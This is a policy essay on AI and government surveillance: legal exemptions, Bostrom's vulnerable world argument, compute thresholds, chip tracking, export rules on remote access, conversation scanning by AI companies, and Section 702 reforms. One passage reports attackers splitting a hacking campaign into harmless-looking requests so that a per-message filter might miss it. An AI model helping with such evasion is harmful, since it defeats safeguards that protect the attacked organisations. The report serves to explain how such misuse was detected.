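The United States has federal privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical and credit records, but no general one. About 20 states have passed general privacy laws of their own. These laws typically let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, but exempt government bodies. Proposals for a general federal law have usually done the same. States have little power to direct federal agencies, although they can restrict those agencies' suppliers.

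Illinois's biometric privacy law is probably the strongest of its kind. It requires companies to get consent before collecting face data and lets people sue those that don't. A lawsuit under it led Clearview to agree in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private businesses nationwide. But the law does not apply to government agencies or to contractors working for state and local government in Illinois, and Clearview kept its police and federal customers outside Illinois.

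State AI laws have adopted similar boundaries. Texas's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits state and local bodies from using AI to identify people from biometric data or pictures gathered online without consent, but only if gathering them would violate people's existing rights. California's SB 53 requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Both laws, like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, depend on what older law permits.

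The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, does not appear to fill the gap. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These commitments are voluntary and concern the companies' own controls. An auditor might check whether OpenAI's filters work but would need the government's cooperation to see what an agency did with the model on a classified network.

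Bills in Congress also concentrate on developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make companies submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release. A bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would let the government block a model by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Such powers might prevent a disaster, but they would not stop an agency from using a safe model to analyse location records it had bought. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company promised to rewrite that part. If Congress overrode state limits on surveillance without replacing them, people would have less protection.

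The US government's civilian uses of AI come under policy rather than law. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects. Its memorandum did not cover national security systems, which now come under Memorandum 11.

### Do the reasons for exemptions hold up?

Secrecy is a good reason to keep oversight of an intelligence agency's AI confidential, but not to go without oversight. A public register of the agency's face-search tools could help a foreign spy avoid them. Under EU rules, police register high-risk systems in a part of the database that the public cannot see, and they leave sensitive details out of their reports. An inspector with security clearance could likewise examine an intelligence service's test results in confidence.

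The treaty argument is stronger, but it applies only to the EU, since the treaty does not bind Britain or the United States. If member states have kept responsibility for national security, an EU regulation cannot take it away. But the treaty does not prevent France or Germany from passing AI rules for their own intelligence services. It also does not explain why the AI Act exempts private contractors more broadly than the court's earlier rulings did.

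Officials also argue that security work cannot wait for paperwork. A service tracking a bomber may need a new tool that night, and an outside certifier might take months to approve it. This is a convincing objection to some of the Act's duties, such as certification before first use. It is much less convincing for keeping logs, which software does automatically, or for measuring how often a tool identifies the wrong person, which helps the service because every false match wastes its officers' time. For emergencies, lawmakers could copy the 24-hour rule for live face recognition.

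The broad exemptions also cover work that is not urgent. Sania and colleagues found that centralised AI systems, particularly those run by security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Irion proposes limiting the security exceptions in international law to national defence, and warns that the United States treats economic security as part of national security. Under that definition, the exceptions could cover surveillance of a trade negotiator as easily as surveillance of a terrorist. A narrower exemption would let agencies keep their methods secret and act first in an emergency, but require them to test their tools, record each search and show the test results and records to an independent inspector.

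## AI safeguards that depend on monitoring

The laws described so far mostly limit what officials may do with AI, or exempt them from limits. Stopping other people from doing dangerous things with AI may require watching them. A regulator cannot enforce a rule on very large models without knowing who is training one, and an AI company cannot stop a customer from using its model to plan a chemical attack without examining what the customer types.

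### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for monitoring everyone comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

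Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

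Bostrom argues that if instructions for mass destruction spread online, states would need surveillance to detect and intercept people preparing to use them. Censorship would fail because other people could rediscover the idea, and controls on materials would fail if the materials were in every kitchen. Punishment would not deter people who are willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would be over 8,000 people today.

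In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar of cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. AI would interpret the recordings and send suspicious scenes to an officer. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so a government might have to build it beforehand and leave it mostly unused.

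Bostrom does not recommend building such a surveillance system. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, does not judge the overall balance of arguments, and calls a system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". His practical suggestions are much narrower, such as having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that nobody else needs to own a machine for making it.

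### Replies to Bostrom

Some critics doubt that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see data showing this. He also complained that Bostrom looked for neglected benefits of stronger government but not for neglected harms. Hanson was writing before capable language models existed. A flat trend in the past is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has invented yet, but it does put the burden of proof on people who want to monitor everyone.

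Bostrom's system would also raise false alarms, as any search for very rare targets does. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter, a system that caught them all could wrongly flag at most one innocent person in 10,000 to stay within that ratio.

Surveillance and heavier policing could also produce more people who want to destroy the world, because totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. His main illustration is a character in a novel, so this is a hypothesis rather than a finding. He would rather map possible technologies in advance and steer away from the worst.

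Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that governments use emergencies to take powers they then keep. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the law underpinned much of the surveillance that Edward Snowden later exposed. If the feared emergency is human extinction, almost any power could seem justified. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that "a global security elite" would decide what humanity needs protecting from.

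These are strong objections to building Bostrom's system now. They are weaker against his general point, because anyone who knew that a bomb could be made at a kitchen table would probably accept a good deal of monitoring. Training frontier AI, however, takes huge numbers of chips that very few factories can make. For now these chips are scarce, like plutonium, so a government can monitor them instead of the public.

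### What each safeguard watches

The table ranks five kinds of monitoring by how close they come to ordinary people. The numbers are rough orders of magnitude.

| What is watched | How many | Data revealed | Who receives it | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and large data centres | Dozens of factories, hundreds of data centres | Chips made, and computing used to train large models | Regulators, mainly from developers | EU developers must report large models; the US federal requirement ended in 2025 |
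| Locations of exported chips | Millions | Where a chip is | Exporters and the US Commerce Department | Proposed in Congress |
| Cloud customers | Thousands of large ones, millions in all | Identity, ownership, amount of computing | Cloud companies, and officials who issue licences | US rule since November 2026 for large customers linked to China and some other countries |
| Users' conversations | Over a billion people | Anything a person types | AI companies, sometimes police | Mostly voluntary |
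| Whole populations | About 8 billion | Nearly everything people say and do | Governments | No country requires anything like Bostrom's tag |

### Measuring the computing behind a model

A compute threshold requires a developer to report a model if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. For a standard language model, engineers estimate that number as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so its developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, which is roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a month at 40% of their peak speed.

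President Biden set the same threshold of 10²⁶ in an October 2023 order, which also required companies to report any very large computing cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These reports reveal almost nothing about the public, but they are only a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below California's threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would have to monitor many more developers.

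### Chips that report their location

American officials want to know whether exported chips stay where the buyer promised to keep them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, states that large-scale smuggling undermines export controls and describes location checks as a leading proposal to strengthen them.

In a location check based on pings, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 kilometres. Using several servers can narrow the area further. The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or what for.

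The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use a mechanism of this kind. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of detecting illegal diversion. Periodic inspections would also meet the requirement. In November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act.

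The chip industry's trade association called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account and put nothing in writing.

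### The November 2026 rule on remote use

A company can use a chip without possessing it. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia. The definition lasted nearly 18 years before officials narrowed it. It is another example of an old legal category that shaped the control of AI.

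The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose parent is based in one of those countries. Suppliers and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing access to American chips.

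Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. OpenAI was using over 2,000 times as many at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would take just over a year to train a model that reached the EU's reporting threshold. The American rule therefore covers companies far smaller than the leading developers, but not ordinary individuals, who don't rent that many chips.

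The government argues that foreign rivals could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber-espionage. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. This is reasonable, since a ban on buying chips achieves little if renting them is legal.

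The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, because officials consider them less dangerous. To rely on that exemption, a data centre must know who its customer is and something about what the customer is doing. Customer checks can also allow officials to loosen a rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that since January 2026 officials have considered some chip sales to China case by case, provided that exporters check their customers and control remote access.

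No general American rule requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers in January 2024 but does not appear to have completed it.

### How AI companies scan conversations

AI companies already examine far more personal material than any of these rules would require. An automated classifier typically scores each message or conversation for signs of dangers such as weapons or child abuse. If the score is high enough, the company may block the answer or send the conversation to a more capable model or an employee. The employee can warn the user, close the account or contact the authorities.

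Software can refuse a request without surveillance, by keeping no record of it. But companies do keep records, partly because some abuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's 2025 privacy terms allow it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven.

Usage records can help AI developers detect misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers had split their work into requests that each looked harmless, so a filter that judged each message alone might have missed the campaign. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

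American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find, but not to look for it. OpenAI sent about 75,000 such reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2025. For threats of violence, companies mostly set their own rules. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but was not reporting people at risk of suicide, to respect their privacy. That October it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

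OpenAI's rule for reporting threats of violence to the police failed in Canada. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the killer's account the previous June over violent conversations. About a dozen employees discussed the account and some wanted to call the police, but the company decided the threat was not imminent and credible enough, and only closed the account. OpenAI later loosened its criteria for reporting accounts to the police and said it would report the same account under the new ones.

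That decision is hard to judge without knowing how many similar accounts turned out to be harmless. If one user in 100,000 wrote something equally alarming, a service with a billion users would have 10,000 people to report. Police could save lives by visiting a few of them, but most would probably be novelists, teenagers or people in distress. OpenAI could publish how many users it reports and what police find, which would let outsiders judge its threshold for reporting without identifying anyone.

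### How existing powers reach the new records

Once a company stores conversations, other people can demand them. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known case of federal agents using a search warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. The Homeland Security agents were investigating a website that hosted child abuse images, and the suspect had told an undercover agent what he had typed into ChatGPT. A judge approved this targeted request, but a company may also volunteer information in an emergency without a warrant.

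Private litigants can also obtain users' conversations. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. The requirement to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Removing names protects free text only weakly, as the experiments on re-identification showed.

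Section 702 could reach further because it requires no individual warrant. An analyst could target a foreigner abroad and seek that person's chats from an American AI company. No official has confirmed doing this, and lawyers could dispute whether a prompt to a machine is a "communication". But AI companies also store customers' files and messages, which makes them similar to the cloud services the law already covers.

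In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider. The earlier definition covered telephone, email and cloud companies, and others with access to communications. In 2022 the surveillance court ruled that an unnamed company fell outside it, and a higher court agreed the next year. The New York Times reported that the case concerned a data centre. The 2024 change added any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could, with exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities.

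Supporters said the law needed updating because the internet had changed since 2008. The Justice Department promised to use the new wording only for the type of company in the court case, but that type is secret. Senator Mark Warner promised to narrow the text, but an attempt to do so later that year failed. Critics, including Senator Wyden, warned that the wording could cover a landlord or a repair firm whose staff can touch a customer's router.

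The plain text of Section 702 seems to cover data centres, whatever officials have promised. The leading AI developers rent much of their computing, so an agency might send an order to the data centre's owner instead of the AI company, which might never learn of it. The owner could hand over little if the data were encrypted and only the AI company had the key. Although Section 702 has lapsed, existing directives remain in force into 2027.

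### Does monitoring spread?

Surveillance of people is often put to new uses. Police have used location records that Google kept for advertising, and tax records kept for collecting revenue have been used to find migrants. Chip controls have also expanded, from physical shipments to China in October 2022 to rules that now require companies on other continents to trace who owns their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the latest step "a logical extension of existing controls". Each extension may be sensible, but the same reasoning could eventually justify checks on small customers and then on what they type.

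People who favour monitoring computing reply that it would mean watching a few hundred buildings, not hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear inspections support their argument. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than a thousand sites, and after decades of tracking uranium it has not begun to watch the public. Inspections can still be misused. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for intercepting military communications. Even that operation targeted a government and did not expose the private lives of millions of people.

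Unlike uranium stores, data centres handle people's conversations. An inspector can count chips or read an electricity meter without learning anything about those people, but might learn a great deal by examining what the chips are processing. The reply is therefore convincing for chip counts, locations and total computing, but much less so for inspecting the processing itself.

Governments could also turn to more intrusive monitoring as AI becomes cheaper to run. If a dangerous model could eventually run on a few ordinary machines, watching large data centres would no longer be enough, and officials would have reason to watch users instead. Slowing the spread of the most dangerous models might therefore protect privacy as well as safety.

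### Checking a model without seeing its data

Privacy-preserving verification lets an inspector confirm a fact about a computer's work without seeing the data. In a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips occasionally save a fingerprint of a model's weights during training. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the weights change, but doesn't reveal them. The developer declares its training runs, and inspectors check that fingerprints from a random sample of chips match the declared runs.

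The sample can be small. If a share q of the chips worked on an undeclared model, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 1%, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of discovery, even in a data centre with 100,000 chips. This assumes that inspectors can choose chips at random and that the fingerprints are genuine.

Confidential computing is closer to everyday use. The chip encrypts data while working on it and issues a signed statement of which program is running, so customers can check that the operator cannot read their conversations. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this feature since the H100, and Apple has used a similar design for its AI cloud since 2024. Zero-knowledge proofs go further. They prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. But they are slow to produce, and in 2024 researchers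 needed up to 15 minutes to prove one calculation by a model with 13 billion weights, which is far smaller than today's best models.

Nobody appears to have publicly shown that these methods work together across a frontier data centre whose owner is uncooperative. Inspectors would need to know that the records covered every chip and that a government holding the chips had not altered them. Rival states would also have to trust chips that one of them had designed.

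Protecting privacy is even harder when conversations are scanned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories afterwards, so that nobody else sees what they read. It describes this as likely to be possible but lists the design as an open question. If a monitor flags a conversation, a person has to review it, and it is no longer private. With a billion users, falsely flagging 0.1% of them would expose a million innocent people.

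Cryptography can prove that a monitor followed its instructions, but not that the instructions were good. Apple faced this problem in 2021, when it announced a system to compare photographs on people's phones with known images of child abuse. Under the design, Apple would learn nothing about an account's photographs until about 30 had matched. Critics objected that governments could make Apple search for other pictures, such as political ones, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before a surveillance system can operate, though he admits that nobody knows how likely this is to work in practice.

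## Measures that limit the data, the buyers and the owners

Apple could easily drop its plan to scan photographs because the scanning had not launched. Most government surveillance is already running, so a reform has to take something away from an agency that uses it. A reform can act at any of the five stages: collection, storage, linking, analysis and action. Early limits are usually more reliable, since nobody can search or leak a record that doesn't exist. They also hinder investigators more, because the record is missing even when there is a good reason to want it.

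### Stopping agencies from buying data

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying sensitive data that they would need a court order to demand. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199. The Washington Examiner's *House ends FISA saga* reports that 90 Republicans and 109 Democrats voted against it, so both parties were split. The Senate never took it up. A new version has been in a House committee since March 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026* (2026). In May the House Appropriations Committee added similar language to a funding bill, as the campaign group Demand Progress announced in *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026). Congress usually has to renew conditions on funding every year, so the funding bill's version would be weaker than a permanent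 law.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). One Republican and three Democrats introduced it in March, and it is still pending. It would bar federal law enforcement agencies from paying companies for personal data about Americans or anyone in the United States. The agencies also could not use data that a city's police had bought, even if they had not asked the city to buy it. They could still buy posts that people had made public themselves, but not location or biometric data. State and local police could keep buying data, but would have to publish their yearly spending, the kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it covered.

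Intelligence agencies would face a similar ban, with an exception for datasets from which Americans cannot reasonably be separated before the purchase. Suppose an agency wanted location data from a prayer app with users worldwide. The broker could leave out phones in the United States, so the agency would have to buy only the foreign part. But the broker could not tell which phones abroad belonged to American tourists, so the agency would get their data too and would have to make every reasonable effort to remove it before using the rest. Some such exception is necessary, but it would give an agency that badly wanted a dataset a reason to decide that separation was impossible.

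The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill because foreign adversaries and private companies could go on buying the same data. That argument has weakened because Congress restricted brokers' sales to adversary countries in April 2024, and Justice Department rules in force since April 2025 bar or restrict bulk sales of sensitive data to China, Russia and several other countries. The bill would still make it harder for agencies to get data, since they can buy it in minutes but need evidence to get a court order.

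A less ambitious reform would make agencies disclose what they buy. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, points out that ODNI published its first report on the intelligence agencies' purchases in September 2026, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. He wants Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement. A report can give totals for each kind of data without naming the apps, which would answer officials who could object that suspects would learn which apps to avoid. If spy agencies can publish such figures, it is hard to see why immigration police can't. Disclosure would give legislators and people who want to sue some facts to start from, though it would not stop any purchase. Congress could require it without first settling what agencies may buy.

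### A warrant to read Americans' messages

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, officials could still search the Section 702 database for an American, but would need a court order to read the messages the search returned or see any other results for which police would need a warrant. They could apparently still see some metadata, such as when the American had contacted a foreign target, and use it to apply for the order.

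Under the bill, officials would not need a new order if they already had one for that person, if the person consented, if they were defending against a cyberattack, or if an emergency threatened death or serious injury. After using the emergency or cyberattack exception, they would have to explain themselves to the surveillance court and Congress within 14 days.

The House has voted on a general warrant requirement at least four times.

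| Date | Proposal | Vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | No money for warrantless searches for Americans | 293–123 | Dropped from the final law |
| June 2015 | The same | 255–174 | Dropped from the final law |
| January 2018 | Warrant requirement in a renewal of Section 702 | 183–233 | Failed |
| April 2024 | Warrant requirement in a renewal of Section 702 | 212–212 | Failed |

In April 2026 Representative Andy Biggs offered the amendment again, but Roll Call's *Surveillance authority reauthorization faces key House floor vote* (2026) reports that the committee controlling debate allowed no amendments. The Washington Examiner's *House passes short term extension of FISA spy authority* reports that party leaders then tried a five-year renewal with small reforms, which failed 200–220, and an 18-month renewal, which failed on a procedural vote, 197–228. The Brennan Center (2026)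 objected that the "warrant requirement" in one draft from the House speaker only restated existing law.

On 11 June, the day before Section 702 lapsed, the House rejected a short extension 198–218. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that 19 Republicans voted against it and that one of them, Thomas Massie, said Republican votes depended on a warrant requirement. Reformers can therefore block a renewal, though they haven't shown that they can pass their own bill.

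Officials argue that a warrant would come too late. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* cites then FBI director Christopher Wray, who said that agents usually run these searches early, before they can show probable cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, have warned that even a "reduction" of the Section 702 powers would endanger troops, according to the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026).

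The exceptions address much of Wray's objection, since officials often defend the searches as a way to warn victims of foreign hackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) also cites the privacy board's 2023 finding that agencies had not shown these searches to have "nearly as significant value as the Section 702 program overall". His objection remains strong for a vague tip about a plot that is not imminent. Investigators would be unable to pursue some of those tips, a limit police already accept when they want to tap an American's phone. The court would also need more staff. If only a tenth of the FBI's 7,413 search terms in 2025 had led to an application, the court would have received about 740, while its older procedure covered 606 targets that year.

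A warrant rule also needs a means of enforcement. From 2018 to 2024 the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading Americans' messages in certain criminal investigations, and Goitein (2026) told Congress that the bureau never complied. The courts may impose a broader requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* notes that the judge in that Brooklyn terrorism case was the first to hold that such searches generally require a warrant, and that the case has gone back to the appeals court.

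### A rule for a model that reads everything

The bill would only partly cover a language model that read the whole collection. It defines a query as the use of "1 or more terms", by hand or automatically, to retrieve information. The warrant requirement applies if a term is associated with an American or someone in the United States, or if finding information about such people is a significant purpose of the search. An analyst's general question about foreigners would meet neither condition, even if the answer named Americans. If the model then searched for one of those Americans by email address, the requirement would apply, and the agency would have to attribute the search to the official who triggered it.

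A rule that closed the gap could be quite short:

If software picks out a person from stored messages who is probably American or in the United States, the agency must treat the result as a search for that person. It must hide the person's name and messages until it has a court order or an exception applies. The software must log every question and every person it hid or revealed.

In the earlier example, an analyst's question about embassy protests led a model to name six organisers, two of them American. The analyst would probably see all six names under the bill, but under the draft rule would see four and a note that the software had hidden two. Organising a lawful protest is not evidence of working for a foreign power, so a court should refuse to reveal the two hidden names. An auditor could later check who had asked the question and how often the software had hidden a name.

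The case becomes harder if one of the Americans has also been sending the guards' shift times to a foreign spy. The analyst might need the hidden messages to show probable cause for seeing them. A judge could read them privately and decide whether to release them, which would take time but spare the analyst from guessing. The analyst could also find them while reading the spy's own mail, as happens now, because the rule restricts only what software picks out.

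The rule has two weaknesses. The software would have to guess who was American, and it might hide a Dutch engineer who wrote fluent English while revealing a student from Ohio who wrote in Arabic. It would also still have read everyone's messages, including those of foreigners. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* predicts that a warrant requirement would leave foreigners unprotected.

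### Deleting records and keeping them apart

If an agency collects R records a year and deletes each one after T years, it eventually holds about R × T records. Cutting the limit from five years to one therefore reduces the number it holds by 80%. This reduction matters more now that a model can process every record the agency keeps.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make agencies destroy unreviewed messages within five years of collection, unless officials could establish that no Americans were involved. The only other exceptions are for court cases and similar proceedings. The NSA's present five-year period starts later, when the certification expires, so the change would be useful but small. New Hampshire is much stricter about number plates. Police there must generally delete a plate reading within three minutes unless it leads to an arrest, a citation or a similar step. Police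 can still use the cameras to find a stolen car, but they generally cannot look up where a driver was months earlier.

Investigators reply that they can't know in advance which records will matter. A body may be found months after a murder, and police could trace Chatrie's movements only because Google had kept his location records. This is a good argument for keeping some records for weeks or months, but a much weaker one for keeping everyone's for years. Police who learn of a crime can also ask a company to preserve the relevant records while they seek a warrant.

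Barriers between agencies limit how much personal data they can link. The bill would require a federal law enforcement agency that gets personal data from another public body to obtain an assurance that the data was not bought in a way forbidden to the agency itself. If the agency later learned otherwise, it would have to destroy the data. The bill would not stop the sharing of tax or Medicaid records, because citizens provide these and no one buys them.

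The failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001 is the best-known case against barriers to sharing data between agencies. The CIA knew that two future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda, and that one had an American visa, but did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. Legal barriers and misunderstandings about them also kept some FBI agents from helping to look for the two men. But the CIA already had their names, so it could have passed on their files without opening whole databases to other agencies. A barrier that lets officials share records on a named suspect if they give a written reason would avoid much of the risk of a similar failure.

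### Local bans and cancelled contracts

In 2019, San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other forces to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match, and that Austin police had made at least 13 such requests. These low numbers suggest that the bans prevented most searches, although they include only the requests that came to light.

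New Orleans restricted face recognition in 2020 and loosened the rules in 2022. In 2023, according to the Post, its police turned to a private network of more than 200 cameras for live alerts, even though the city's rules did not allow this. The police chief paused the alerts in 2025.

Cancelling a plate-reader contract has similar limits. When Evanston, Illinois, ended its agreement with Flock in 2025, the company removed cameras, then put some back without permission, and the city had to order it to take them down. A driver leaving Evanston still passes cameras in other towns, and homeowners' associations can keep their own cameras. Nobody appears to have measured how often police in cities that cancelled contracts now rely on data from neighbouring towns.

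Police object that a total ban on face searches also protects murderers. As a compromise, Massachusetts has since 2021 generally required its police to get a court order for a face search, which the state police, the FBI or the driving-licence registry then carries out. Such a rule also gives police less reason to ask another town for help, because they have a legal way to run the search in a serious case.

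### How two completed reforms turned out

The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. Congress voted to end the practice in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden disclosed it, and collection stopped that November. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could request those of people within two steps of an approved target. This was a real limit, but in 2018 the agency still received about 434 million records, including duplicates, while pursuing 11 targets.

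The NSA found that companies had sent it records it had no right to receive under the replacement system. It deleted everything it had collected under that system and stopped using it in early 2019. The law behind the system expired in March 2020, nearly seven years after the disclosure. The privacy board found that the system had cost about $100 million and produced 15 intelligence reports, so ending it probably did little harm to security.

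Just Security argues that bulk collection continues on a far greater scale through commercial purchases. That is fair about the amount of data, but there is little evidence that agencies started buying location data because they had lost phone records. A closer equivalent to the old phone records collection is a programme in which AT&T searches its own call records for police. Wired reported in 2023 that the programme covered more than a trillion domestic records a year. It began before Snowden's disclosures, and the 2015 law did not affect it.

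A court ruling ended SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records on tax, benefits, housing, debts and other matters to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. Campaigners, a trade union and two writers sued in 2018. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, largely because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

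Dutch officials kept linking records after SyRI ended. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch programme Argos found in 2022 that officials had continued neighbourhood investigations with a slightly altered method. Parliament also passed a law, in force since 2025, that lets several partnerships of public bodies pool data against fraud and organised crime. Critics call it "Super SyRI", which is somewhat unfair because the law has a narrower purpose and more safeguards, but it did restore some of the data-sharing that campaigners against SyRI had objected to.

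Both reforms ended a named programme, but officials could still pursue the same aim by another method. This supports the idea of path dependence. It is also a reason to prefer laws that define what an agency may not learn, such as an American's movements without a court order, over laws that close a particular database. The phone-records case is more encouraging, because the replacement collected less and then failed because of its own shortcomings.

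### Watchdogs outside the president's reach

A rule's effectiveness depends partly on the body that checks compliance. Since *Slaughter*, Congress has had little prospect of protecting a watchdog inside the executive branch from dismissal by the president, as the privacy board's loss of its quorum shows. Congress could give more of this work to its own Government Accountability Office. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court has held that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so the office could inspect an agency and publish its findings but could not order the agency to stop a practice.

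Intelligence agencies have long resisted inspection by this office, partly because every extra person with access to secrets might reveal them. That risk exists, but the largest leaks of recent decades came from people who worked for the agencies or the armed forces, and overseers need far less access than the staff they oversee. The U.S. House bill would also require inspectors general to audit surveillance applications and would define what counts as an injury in lawsuits over surveillance. That definition might help plaintiffs like those in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, although judges would still decide whether it satisfied the Constitution.

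### Competition policy

Regulators can make it easier for customers to switch suppliers without having to break up any company. From January 2027 an EU law will ban cloud companies from charging customers to move their data elsewhere. In September 2025 an American judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but barred it from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its AI assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with rivals.

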